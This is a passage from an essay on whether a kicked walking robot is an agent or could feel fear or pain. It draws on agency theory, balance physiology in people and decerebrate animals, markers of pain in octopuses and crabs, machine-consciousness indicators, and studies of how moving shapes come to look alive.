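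Whether a system represents a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is either. A thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees, but the person who turned it is the one who wanted that temperature. A creature can also benefit greatly from a result it doesn't represent. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This removes its rivals for the foster parents' attention, but the chick surely doesn't know that this is the purpose.

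### What the robot has to lose

The cuckoo would go hungry if it failed, and a robot that falls may break. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions that make having something to lose part of being an agent. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, it must be the source of its own activity, and it must regulate that activity by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by a standard that no observer has supplied. Their clearest case is a bacterium that swims towards food. Its chemistry constantly rebuilds the cell, including its membrane, and the cell breaks down if this stops.

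The table gives their verdicts on five cases, followed by the result of applying their conditions to a kicked robot:

| Case | An individual in its own right? | Source of the activity? | A norm of its own? | Agent in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
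| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legged robot recovering from a kick | No | Arguably | No | No |

*Individuality.* Barandiaran and colleagues define an individual as a network of processes that depend on one another to keep going. A liver soon dies outside the body, but a knee motor can lie on a shelf for years and still work once bolted back onto the robot. They remark that people usually call robots agents for two other reasons: the parts hold together mechanically, and the whole performs to a standard that an observer or designer finds useful.

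*Source of the activity.* They describe a system and its surroundings with three equations, which in simplified form are:

rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and p stands for some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its surroundings alike. The third applies only at certain times and describes how the system changes the conditions of the interaction. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver's muscles started the dive.

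A robot that puts a foot down also changes p, because its body now pivots about a different point, and that seems enough to meet the condition. In a footnote, however, Barandiaran and colleagues add that a part which regulates the system by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts on it like a constraint from outside. The H1-2's controller responds to the robot's posture, but what it treats as upright stays the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty. A strict reader could therefore say that the controller moves the robot, rather than the robot moving itself.

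*A norm of its own.* The bacterium has to keep feeding and rebuilding itself or it will cease to exist, so some things are good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is watching. A robot is still a robot when someone switches it off, and it would probably last longest in its crate, since walking wears out its joints. It may seem to have something to lose, because a fall can crack a camera or bend a leg. Balancing prevents some of this damage, but it doesn't make or repair any part of the machine, and a technician had to repair Atlas after its bad tumble.

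Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium and stays there without doing anything, while a cell that reaches chemical equilibrium is dead. The robot is somewhere between the marble and the cell, because it has to work to stay upright but not to stay in existence.

Someone who thinks the robot is an agent could look for a smaller individual within it. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, and they allow that habits or loops of sensing and moving might sustain themselves. Walking looks like such a loop, since each step puts the body in position for the next. But the walking does nothing to sustain the controller it relies on. The controller's weights are the same after a month in storage, whereas a person's habit tends to fade without practice.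 A robot that returned to a dock to recharge would come slightly closer to sustaining itself, and one that also made and replaced its own worn parts would come much closer. A fall could then be bad for the robot as well as for its owner.

The conditions may be too strict. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging seems to be something the bee does. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the norm comes from the colony, since they allow for norms that a larger group sustains, but then it is less clear why a norm from a robot's makers could never count. Popa uses their conditions to credit AI systems with minimal agency, but she also counts norms that designers set. This is a substantial change, because Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an observer's standards are not enough. A robot that recovers from a kick could have minimal agency under Popa's version, but doesn't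 under the original.

### The demand for an account

People can explain their goals, which neither a bacterium nor Spot can do. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. A man sawing a plank may answer that he is making a shelf. If he doesn't know that the plank belongs to Smith, the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" doesn't apply. "Why?" also doesn't apply to a movement he discovers only by observing it, such as a jerk of his leg.

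Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), asked whether a creature cares which of its desires it acts on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to give in to that desire. The second is a *higher-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

Spot can't explain why it does what it does, and nothing in its published design suggests that it has attitudes towards its own desires. If agency requires being able to explain one's goals, then Spot is not an agent, but neither is an eleven-month-old who crawls round a sofa to reach a ball, or a dog that scratches at the door to be let out. Pointing out that the baby will learn to talk doesn't do much to defend this requirement, because the dog won't, and the baby already seems to be going after the ball.

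Neither philosopher drew that conclusion. Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it can't express one. Frankfurt classed young children and animals as wantons, but he was explaining what it is to be a person, which is more than being an agent. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs a boy moves with strings. Only the first spider makes its own movements, and that difference doesn't depend on whether spiders can explain themselves.

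The best reply to the demand for an account is therefore that only full agency requires one. Spot doesn't have full agency, but babies and dogs show that a creature can have minimal agency without being able to explain itself. Butlin likewise says that reflecting on one's motives isn't essential to agency. This reply answers the objection but doesn't establish that the robot has minimal agency. A robot with a learned balance policy is a minimal agent on Butlin's view, but not on that of Barandiaran and colleagues, because nothing is at stake for it.

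Recovering from a shove is a poor test of full agency, even in people. A man who steps into a flower bed may explain that someone pushed him, which gives the cause of his step but no reason for it. His agency would be clearer if he could have caught himself but chose to fall, for example because his next step would have landed on a toddler. Engineers could program a robot to fall in that situation, but to act as the man does, it would have to recognise the toddler as a reason to fall, and also recognise other reasons to fall that nobody had listed.

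Butlin (2023) suggests an intermediate case in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a system could choose a step because of where the model predicted it would lead. It still might not be able to explain why it chose that step, or to reconsider whether staying upright was worth the effort.

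### Asking a robot why it stumbled

Some recent humanoids have a language model above their balance controller, so we can now imagine asking one for an account of its goals. The humanoid maker Figure AI announced such a system, Helix 02, in 2026. In the company's demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes 61 consecutive actions in four minutes without human intervention, including closing a drawer with a hip.

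A summary of Figure AI's technical write-up, also headed *Introducing Helix 02*, describes three layers. System 2 handles language, scenes and goals, and decides the order of behaviours. System 1 turns System 2's output into target joint positions for the whole body 200 times a second. System 0 handles balance and contact with a 10-million-parameter network that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and by reinforcement learning in simulation, and System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

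Figure AI's *Helix*, which describes the system's predecessor, explains that the layers run at different speeds because models that understand images and language are general but slow, while policies that control movement are fast but not general. The earlier system's language layer ran 7 to 9 times a second, according to *Figure Helix*. If Helix 02's language layer runs at a similar speed, it completes two or three cycles during a 0.3-second recovery step, while System 0 sends 300 commands. The language layer can't be choosing each correction, though it could still describe them afterwards.

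If the robot staggered at the sink and recovered, someone might ask it what happened. Figure would first have to let System 2 answer in sentences, since in the summary its output goes to System 1. The layers pass instructions downwards, from goals to joint targets to motor commands, so System 2 would need information to come back up before it could report what System 0 had computed. Without that information, System 2 could still produce a sensible answer from the lurch in the camera's view and the many descriptions of people tripping in its training text. "I slipped and caught myself" might be true, but someone who had watched the video could have said the same.

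A humanoid project at Carnegie Mellon University has a similar division. Its *System Implementation* says the project used an Nvidia model whose upper layer takes in images and language and passes a vector to the network that produces the joint actions. A separate learned controller handles the weight of whatever the robot is carrying. If the upper layer could talk about a heavy box, it would rely on how the box looked and what people had said about it, unless the engineers also gave it the controller's readings.

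If System 0 kept a log that System 2 could read, the robot could report that its body had tilted eight degrees to the left and that its left leg had moved outwards. This report would draw on the controller's inputs and outputs. The computation between them would be harder to put into words, because it consists of a great many multiplications, none of which need correspond to a thought such as "I am about to fall".

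An experiment could show whether a robot's answers depend on its controller. Engineers could make the robot stumble the same way twice, once by shoving it from behind and once by feeding its controller a false tilt reading. If the robot said both times that someone had pushed it, it would probably be basing its answer on how the stumble looked. If it could tell the two stumbles apart, and the engineers had ruled out touch and other sensors as the source, some information from the controller must have reached the language layer.

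People can't report how their spinal cord and cerebellum keep them upright either, so a robot's ignorance of its own balance calculations doesn't disqualify it from giving accounts. But a woman who trips does know, without looking, that she has thrown out a hand. Anscombe thought that people also know their intentional actions without observing themselves. A System 2 that relied on the camera would have to watch its own recovery to know about it.

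The robot could explain why it puts away the dishes better than why it stays upright. System 2 selects the next behaviour, so if the robot said that it had opened the dishwasher to put the plates away, that goal could really have led to the movement. If someone asked for a cup instead, System 2 could select a different behaviour. But System 2 doesn't control whether the robot tries to stay upright, because training built that into the weights of System 0. Even if the robot said it no longer minded falling over, System 0 would still steady it after the next shove.

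## Fear and pain: what feeling would add to balance

People also keep their balance mostly without deciding to. Physiologists have timed how quickly people's muscles respond to a push, and in animals they have cut the connections between parts of the brain and the legs to see which corrections remain. The results matter for the kicked robot because fear can't explain a correction that begins before the person or animal has noticed the push.

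### Muscles that act before the person does

When something suddenly displaces an arm, the body corrects it in stages. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, puts the earliest correction at 20 to 45 milliseconds, and spinal circuits alone produce it. A later reflex, at about 50 to 100 milliseconds, also uses pathways above the spinal cord and adjusts for the mechanics of the whole arm. A deliberate reaction takes more than 100 milliseconds.

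Balance responses have similar timing. Colebatch, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Large Evoked Responses and Synchronisation Recorded over the Cerebellum in Human Subjects*, attached ten standing adults to a motor that pulled their shoulders backwards with up to about 19 newtons of force, and asked them to keep their balance without stepping. A calf muscle relaxed after about 76 milliseconds, and a muscle at the front of the shin began to contract after 90 to 94 milliseconds. The participants felt that the shortest pulls, which lasted 75 and 115 milliseconds, were over before they could have responded deliberately with their legs. When the motor briefly let go instead of pulling, six of the ten didn't notice.

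The automatic response isn't always faster than a deliberate one. In *Postural responses to anterior and posterior perturbations applied to the upper trunk*, the shin muscle responded to a backward disturbance sooner than people could tense it on purpose, but after a forward push the automatic response was no faster than a deliberate one. In some people, the first contraction worked against the recovery.

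People can also correct a movement they haven't noticed. Tisserand, Rasman and colleagues (2022), in *Unperceived motor actions of the balance system interfere with the causal attribution of self-motion*, had ten blindfolded people stand on a robotic platform that reproduced the mechanics of balancing. The platform tipped them by less than a tenth of a degree at various speeds, and they said which way it had moved them. When the machine held them still, they did better the faster it tipped them, and were right up to 95% of the time. When they had to balance for themselves, they were right only 19% of the time at one of the middle speeds, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their bodies had detected the tilt and moved the other way, and they mistook this correction for the platform's movement. They could hardly have been afraid of a tilt they didn't know about, so fear can't explain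 why they corrected it.

Awareness of a larger loss of balance may lag too. In *Perceived Timing of Auditory and Inertial Cues During a Postural Perturbation*, Lupo (2015) found that a fall had to begin about 44 milliseconds before a sound for younger adults to judge the two simultaneous, and about 88 milliseconds before for older adults. These figures compare the timing of two perceptions, so they don't measure when either became conscious. The lag may also depend partly on how the experimenter spaces the sounds.

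Fear could still arise later in the stagger. According to *An Initial Passive Phase That Limits the Time to Recover*, a standing person who falls has up to 750 milliseconds before hitting the ground, which is long enough to notice and perhaps to be frightened. Fear may well contribute to a late grab at a railing. The cortex also responds to the disturbance. Jansen, Mensink and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical responses to balance perturbations persist without active postural control*, found that this response persisted when a machine moved people passively and their balance-correcting muscle activity dropped by about 30 to 60%. The response may therefore reflect surprise more than the control of balance.

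### Balance without a forebrain

A *decerebrate* animal is one in which a surgeon has disconnected the forebrain, including the cortex, from the rest of the nervous system. Deliagina, Beloozerova and colleagues (2014), in *Contribution of supraspinal systems to generation of automatic postural responses*, review experiments in which decerebrate rabbits on a tilting platform still corrected their posture, though more weakly than intact rabbits. Deliagina and colleagues conclude that the basic circuits for these corrections are in the brainstem, cerebellum and spinal cord. They think these parts probably also start the corrections in people, but the human evidence is indirect.

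Cats gave similar results. Honeycutt, Gottschall and Nichols (2009), in *Electromyographic Responses From the Hindlimb Muscles of the Decerebrate Cat*, tested ten decerebrate cats on a surface that shifted horizontally. An intact cat pushes back in one of two general directions rather than directly against each shift. Honeycutt and Nichols (2010), in *The Decerebrate Cat Generates the Essential Features of the Force Constraint Strategy*, found the main features of this pattern in decerebrate cats too.

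Cutting the spinal cord does far more damage to balance. In *Weight Support and Balance During Perturbed Stance in the Chronic Spinal Cat*, Macpherson and Fung (1999) trained four cats to stand after the cut. All four could bear their own weight, and three could stand alone for about ten seconds once someone had steadied them. When the platform moved, their hind-leg muscles responded late and weakly, and only muscles already helping to hold the cat up responded at all. In *Stance control in the chronic spinal cat*, Pratt, Fung and Macpherson followed one cat for a year, and it managed to stand for up to 45 seconds. Stepping survives better than balance. Chvatal (2013) notes that animals can still step on a treadmill after the cut, although they lack sideways balance. In *Spinal Sensorimotor Circuits Play a Prominent Role in Hindlimb Locomotor Recovery*, cats that had recovered from two partial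 cuts stepped with their hind legs the day after a complete cut.

The brains of these cats were intact, so the cats could presumably still be frightened. But signals from the brain could no longer travel down the spinal cord to the hind legs, so fear can't explain the small corrections that the hind legs made.

A spinal cord can produce flexible behaviour. Alsmith (2011), in *The Structuring Body*, recounts how the nineteenth-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger put a patch of paper soaked in weak acid on the back of a headless frog. The hind leg on that side wiped it off. Pflüger cut off the leg and applied more acid, and after a longer delay the other leg did the wiping. This led him to suppose that the frog had a "spinal soul". In 1986, Berkinblit, Feldman and Fukson restricted a frog's knee to about 5 degrees of movement, when a wipe normally takes about 50, and the first wipe still succeeded,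 as it did when they loaded the leg with a weight equal to its own. This is persistent and plastic behaviour in Nagel's sense. Alsmith doesn't credit the frog with a soul, but he places it well above passive walking machines on a scale of agency.

Deliagina and colleagues also describe how experimenters attached a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a motorised platform and let signals from neurons in its brainstem steer the platform, which kept the animal upright. A swimming lamprey will also tilt towards a light shone on one eye and then resist being moved from that position. The robot with its sensor mounted askew would behave in much the same way.

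The experiments don't establish that all this balancing goes on without feeling. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex, partly because children born with almost no cortex smile and cry in response to what happens around them. If he is right, a decerebrate rabbit might be frightened on its platform. But the experiments do support the idea, suggested by the dog on the ice, that recovering balance is weak evidence of felt fear even in animals. Much the same correction occurs when fear would come too late to cause it or can't affect the legs.

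### What fear would change

A frightened animal does more than regain its balance. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that an emotion is an internal state that changes many behaviours at once. In their account, the state outlasts its trigger, grows with the strength of the threat, is positive or negative, and carries over into other situations. They left open whether the animal also feels anything.

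Anderson's group tested the idea on fruit flies in 2015 by repeatedly passing a shadow over them, as a predator might. The flies ran and hopped more as the shadows continued, and they stayed agitated for a while afterwards. Hungry flies left their food and took some time to return. One lasting state would explain these reactions better than a separate reflex for each.

Fear in this sense also affects human balance. When people stand at the edge of a high platform, they tend to lean back and stiffen their ankles, so their sway becomes smaller and quicker. The threat changes how they stand before anything disturbs their balance, whereas a recovery reflex starts only after a disturbance.

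The published controller of Unitree's H1-2 has nothing as broad as fear. Its network receives only the current sensor readings and its own previous command, which leaves almost no room to store a state of alarm. Once the robot is upright and still after a push, its readings and commands are much the same as they were before. It would be no more cautious before a second push an hour later than it was before the first.

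Engineers could give a robot a longer memory for danger. Suppose its software updates a number, D, once a second:

new D = 0.99 × old D + size of any shove

D decays by 1% a second, so after a shove of size 10 it would take about 69 seconds to fall to 5. While D was high, the robot could take shorter steps, put down anything fragile, stay off stairs and keep away from people. If it also learned to avoid whatever raised D, it would meet most of Anderson and Adolphs's conditions, though few people would say that such a number feels like anything.

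The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would call this a defensive state, not fear. He spent decades studying rats that freeze at a tone they have learned to associate with an electric shock. In "Coming to Terms with Fear" (2014), he argued that researchers, himself included, had caused confusion by calling the mechanism behind the freezing a fear system. He called it a *defensive circuit*, which detects a threat and produces freezing, a faster heartbeat and hormone release. Fear, in his view, is the conscious experience of being in danger, and in people it depends on further processing, mostly in the cortex.

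There is human evidence that the defensive circuit's responses and the feeling of fear can occur separately. People may sweat at a threatening picture shown too briefly for them to report seeing it, without saying that they are afraid. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three patients with damage to the amygdala, a central part of the defensive circuit, breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three panicked.

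Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, thought that ancient circuits below the cortex produce the feeling as well as the behaviour. He pointed out that electrically stimulating some of them makes people report terror. If he was right, a rat that freezes is probably afraid. Even then, his claim wouldn't easily extend to a robot, because it was about particular circuits in mammalian brains, and the danger number resembles them only in some of its effects.

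### Damage signals and pain

Most viewers who feel sorry for Spot are thinking of pain as well as fear. *Nociception* is the detection of actual or threatened damage, while pain is an unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it. A man with a completely severed spinal cord may pull his foot away from a pin he can't feel, because the reflex runs through the cord below the injury. An amputee may feel pain in a foot he no longer has.

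A kick doesn't necessarily cause even nociception in a robot. The H1-2's controller has no sensor for contact or damage, so it receives the kick only as a change in rotation and joint angles. A soft strap that pulled the robot over at the same speed would produce much the same readings. Xu and colleagues penalised the G1 for collisions, but only during training. Many robots do monitor their motors' temperature and cut the power before one burns out, which is a simple kind of nociception.

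In late 2025, a team led by Xinge Yu at City University of Hong Kong described a more ambitious system in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, an electronic skin that turns pressure into electrical pulses, somewhat as nerves do. Pulses from an ordinary touch go to the robot's central processor. If the pressure exceeds a threshold, the skin sends a stronger signal straight to the motors, and the limb pulls back without waiting for the processor. Each patch of skin also sends a regular pulse while it is intact. When a cut stops the pulse, the robot can locate the damage, and someone can replace the patch, which attaches with magnets.

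The skin's response is closer to nociception combined with a withdrawal reflex than to the pain and injury perception the team describes. The man with the severed cord has both without feeling pain. The design could still be useful, since a robot that drops a hot pan quickly will need fewer repairs.

On a legged robot, such a reflex could cause a fall, because the robot would lose its support if something sharp made it pull back the leg bearing its weight. When a person treads on a nail, the spinal cord bends the injured leg and also stiffens the other one to take the load. Engineers could copy this too, and a viewer would then see the robot snatch up its foot, hop and steady itself. It would look painful, but in people the spinal cord controls both the bending and the stiffening.

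### Checking the robot against animals

Because nobody can observe an animal's pain directly, biologists look for behaviour that is hard to explain as a reflex. In 2021, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. Some of the team's eight criteria were anatomical, such as having nociceptors connected to brain regions that combine information. Others were behavioural, including weighing an injury against other needs, tending wounds, learning to avoid harm and valuing pain relief.

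In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells to test whether crabs weigh one need against another. The crabs were more likely to abandon a shell if it was of a kind they liked less. A simple escape reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell.

In 2021, Robyn Crook tested octopuses for several markers of pain. She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and kept the animal in a chamber it had previously liked. Afterwards it avoided that chamber. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. Uninjured ones did not, so the anaesthetic seems to have appealed to the injured animals only because it relieved something. The injured animals also scraped away skin at the injection site with their beaks.

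A robot would have to do something comparable after a kick for the same reasoning to apply:

| Marker | What a kicked robot would have to do | What current robots do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Put up with more kicks to reach a charger when its battery is low than when it is full | Training fixes the relative weight of the H1-2's rewards, and battery level isn't among its published inputs |
| Guarding a wound | Protect a damaged leg and keep people away from it, even when the leg still works | A robot may limp because a joint responds badly, but the H1-2 can't sense damage |
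| Lasting avoidance | Keep away from the person or place days later, without an engineer's instruction | Spot doesn't learn from its own slips |
| Learning from relief | Seek out whatever had stopped the damage signal, but only while damaged | Nothing in the published controllers of Spot or the H1-2 does this |

The kicked robots therefore show none of these markers, though that doesn't prove they feel nothing. A newborn baby can't avoid a doctor who hurt it either, but its nervous system and close biological relationship to us are evidence that it feels pain.

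A robot that showed one of the markers might still not feel pain. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues gave rats with severed spinal cords a shock to the hind leg whenever the leg hung down. The legs learned to stay bent, which reduced the shocks, although no signal from the leg could reach the brain. Evidence of pain is much stronger when several markers occur together and the animal uses the same information for different purposes.

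In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch warns of a further difficulty with machines, which he calls the *gaming problem*. An artificial system trained on human behaviour can reproduce the behaviour we use as evidence of sentience, whether or not it feels anything. A language model can write a convincing complaint of pain because it was trained on many descriptions of pain. The same behaviour would be much stronger evidence of sentience in an octopus, which has not learned from such descriptions.

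This warning applies fully to a robot that whimpers when someone kicks it. Its makers would have chosen the sound because people associate it with pain, and a motion sensor and a loudspeaker would be enough to produce it. The warning applies less to balance, because no term in the H1-2's reward scored how distressed the robot looked. The H1-2's stagger is still poor evidence of feeling, because a good controller would produce it whether or not the robot felt anything.

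The difference is smaller when engineers train robots partly on recordings of people, as Xu and colleagues and Figure AI did. If some of those people flung up their arms in fear, a robot could learn the gesture without feeling the fear. A viewer who recognised the gesture as fearful would be right about its origin.

### Whether any machine could feel

In "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978), Dennett doubted that a computer could feel pain because he thought our ordinary idea of pain is inconsistent. He imagined designing a robot around everything scientists know about human pain, with counterparts for the pathways that carry damage signals, direct attention and produce distress. Critics would still say that something was missing, and he thought the inconsistency would always allow that objection.

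In one of Dennett's examples, some patients who take morphine say that they are still in pain but no longer mind it. We tend to believe that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, and also that pain is by its nature something one minds. These patients make it hard to believe both. If our description of pain is inconsistent, neither a robot nor a human being could satisfy it. Dennett expected scientists to develop a better theory of pain, and our intuitions to change with it. He saw no reason in principle why a robot couldn't have pain as that theory described it.

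Dennett's argument gives little reason to think that today's kicked robots feel pain, because Spot has no counterpart to most of the pain system that his imaginary robot copied. But the argument does count against anyone who says that no arrangement of parts could ever feel pain and relies only on how obvious this seems.

In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers start by making robots more vulnerable. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within limits or die, and Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is doing this. They suggested building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could register the condition of its own body and act to preserve it. They argued that such a machine could have something equivalent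 to feeling.

In a robot of this kind, a kick might tear the robot's skin and lower its internal pressure, and it might then abandon its errand, protect the tear and look for a repair station. A near fall would matter to it because of what a fall could do to its body. The H1-2, by contrast, steps the same way on foam as on concrete, unless the floor changes its motion. A critic can reply that Man and Damasio have described a machine that looks after itself, but that they need a further argument to show that doing so would feel like anything to the machine.

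The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more doubtful about machines. In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025), he questioned the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computer's program can move to different hardware, but what a brain does is much harder to separate from what it is made of. Neurons are living cells that have to maintain themselves, and Seth thinks conscious experience is rooted in the brain's regulation of a living body. He suspects that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as even a perfect simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

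Seth and Damasio both connect feeling with the regulation of a body, but they would probably judge a soft robot differently. A conventional chip, which has no metabolism to maintain, could keep the robot's pressure and charge within limits. On Seth's view, this could be the wrong sort of regulation. He offers his view as a hypothesis about how consciousness works, so it is open to correction, unlike Ziff's claim that only the living can feel. He also allows that machines could become better candidates for consciousness as they become more like living things.

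In "Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues made the opposite assumption, for the sake of argument, that the right computation is enough for consciousness. They drew 14 indicators of consciousness from current scientific theories. A system with more of these indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single indicator is decisive. The group developed the method further in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025.

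Two of the indicators are particularly relevant to a walking robot. The *agency* indicator is learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially with flexible responses to competing goals. A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning meets at least part of this, if its past training counts as learning. It is much weaker on competing goals, because training set the balance between staying upright and sparing the joints, and the finished policy can't change that balance to give more weight to, say, its left knee.

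A system meets the *embodiment* indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. A model-predictive controller has such a model, although engineers supplied it. A learned policy may have acquired something similar. Engineers could test this by checking whether the network represents the tilt that its own next step will cause separately from the tilt that a push causes. Tisserand and colleagues' participants sometimes confused the two kinds of tilt, although they were certainly conscious.

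Even a walking policy with both indicators would lack most of the others. One of these is a *global workspace*, a limited store of information that many specialised parts of a system can use at once. A network that turns joint readings into joint commands does not obviously need one. The indicators also concern consciousness in general rather than fear or pain in particular, so a robot could conceivably experience its own movements without finding it unpleasant to be knocked over.

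## Projection: why a staggering machine looks alive

Someone who knows that Spot's controller contains nothing like a pain system may still wince and feel sorry for the robot when a person kicks it, because some kinds of movement look alive to us almost at once. Psychologists have studied these movements since the 1940s, mostly with shapes far simpler than a robot. More recently, they have shown people videos of someone kicking, shoving or dismantling a real robot.

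### Shapes that fight and hide

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard cut-outs and shifting them slightly between exposures. When they asked 34 women to write down what happened, only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds.

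Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. The disc, which has no face and doesn't tremble, seemed frightened because it withdrew while the triangles were fighting and never hit the large one.

The disc's movement into the house could equally have been a chase or a search, and viewers decided which from what the other shapes were doing. Similarly, a robot that steps backwards probably looks frightened because a man with a hockey stick is standing in front of it. In an empty laboratory, the same step might look like a machine adjusting its feet.

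Viewers also had to decide which shape was causing a movement. At one point the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and at the moment of contact the small one moves off in the same direction. Viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one and drive it back. When Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to a third group, those viewers saw the small triangle as the one hitting.

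When two things move together in contact, as a triangle and the door do in the film, timing doesn't show which one is moving the other. Every viewer still saw the triangle pushing or pulling the door. The triangle moves by itself elsewhere in the film, but the door never does.

The same analysis applies to the kicked robot. Viewers should attribute Spot's sideways lurch to the man's foot, because the lurch continues the direction of the kick. They should attribute the recovery to the robot, because its legs step out, slow the body and steady it while nothing visible is pushing them. Viewers have also just watched Spot walk through an office by itself, which makes it more like the triangle than the door. They would do the same for a marionette if they couldn't see the strings, just as viewers attributed movement to the cardboard triangles when hands out of shot were moving them.

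### Moving without a push, and against gravity

The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted like a caterpillar. According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, the viewers described an animal crawling, without being prompted. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* describes simpler experiments by Tremoulet and Feldman, in which a single shape crossed an empty background. Changes in its speed and direction were enough to make it seem alive, especially if it stayed pointed along its path.

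*Pupil size changes reveal dogs’ sensitivity to motion cues* describes one explanation, the "energy violation" hypothesis, which holds that a moving body looks alive when its motion would require a hidden source of energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplied the energy. Spot does have a hidden energy source, its battery, but an electric toothbrush has one too, so having one is not evidence of a mind.

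Objects without their own source of energy tend to fall, so upward movement is a simple visual cue that something has one. Adults judge upward-moving dots to be alive more often than downward-moving ones. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) tested whether chicks need experience to respond to this difference. They hatched chicks in complete darkness, then placed each one between two screens for 20 minutes. A red disc accelerated upwards on one screen and downwards on the other, both at the rate of a falling object.

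Indifferent chicks would have had a preference score of about 50% for the upward disc. The median was 60.5% among the 55 chicks in this experiment, and 63.2% in another experiment where the discs moved at constant speed. The chicks strongly preferred the downward disc to a blank screen, so they weren't fleeing it. Bliss and colleagues conclude that upward movement can serve as a cue of life before an animal has seen anything move. That interpretation is reasonable, but the preference was modest, and a chick may approach a disc without taking it for a living thing.

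Dogs seem to notice self-started movement too. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* describes a study in which dogs watched a video of a person dropping an object, and the same video in reverse, so that the object appeared to start moving by itself. Their pupils changed size significantly during the reversed version but not during the original.

A leaning robot that straightens up visibly moves against gravity, and Atlas does so more dramatically when it gets up off the floor. A roly-poly toy's head also rises after every push, though nothing in the toy senses the tilt. Movement against gravity can therefore make something look alive even when it has no feedback, let alone a goal.

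Gravity also affects how limbs move. *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* notes that newborn babies are less attracted to a display of an animal's moving joints when it is upside down, even though the joints move together in the same way. A legged robot and an animal have to catch their weight under the same gravity, and the capture point calculation applies roughly to both. A robot's stagger can therefore resemble an animal's even if no engineer tried to copy it.

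Infants are also more inclined to treat an unfamiliar moving object as pursuing a goal if it reaches the goal by different routes, according to *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*. Nagel called this variation in route plasticity, and philosophers have proposed it as a mark of goal-directed behaviour. A video of a robot recovering from a kick on the left and then from one on the right gives viewers this cue.

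### A shape that struggles up a hill

The best-known struggling shape comes from an experiment on infants. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden disc with large plastic eyes that tried to climb a steep hill. It failed twice. On the third attempt, either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. When the babies were then offered both characters, most reached for the helper.

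The experimenters designed the disc to look as though it was trying to climb. Hamlin (2015) explains in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that it slowed down on the way up, as if fighting gravity, and sped up on the way down, as if falling. Its pupils pointed uphill throughout. For comparison, other babies watched the characters push an eyeless block that never moved by itself, and these babies showed no preference for the character that pushed it up.

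Another team, led by Damian Scarf, suspected that the babies simply liked bouncing, because the climber bounced at the top after the helper pushed it up. In their version, babies preferred whichever character they had seen with a bouncing climber, even if it was the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the babies might not have realised what Scarf's climber was trying to do, because it moved fast throughout and had loose pupils that gravity pulled downhill. When she showed new babies both sets of videos, 20 of 24 chose the helper in her version and 9 of 24 did in Scarf's.

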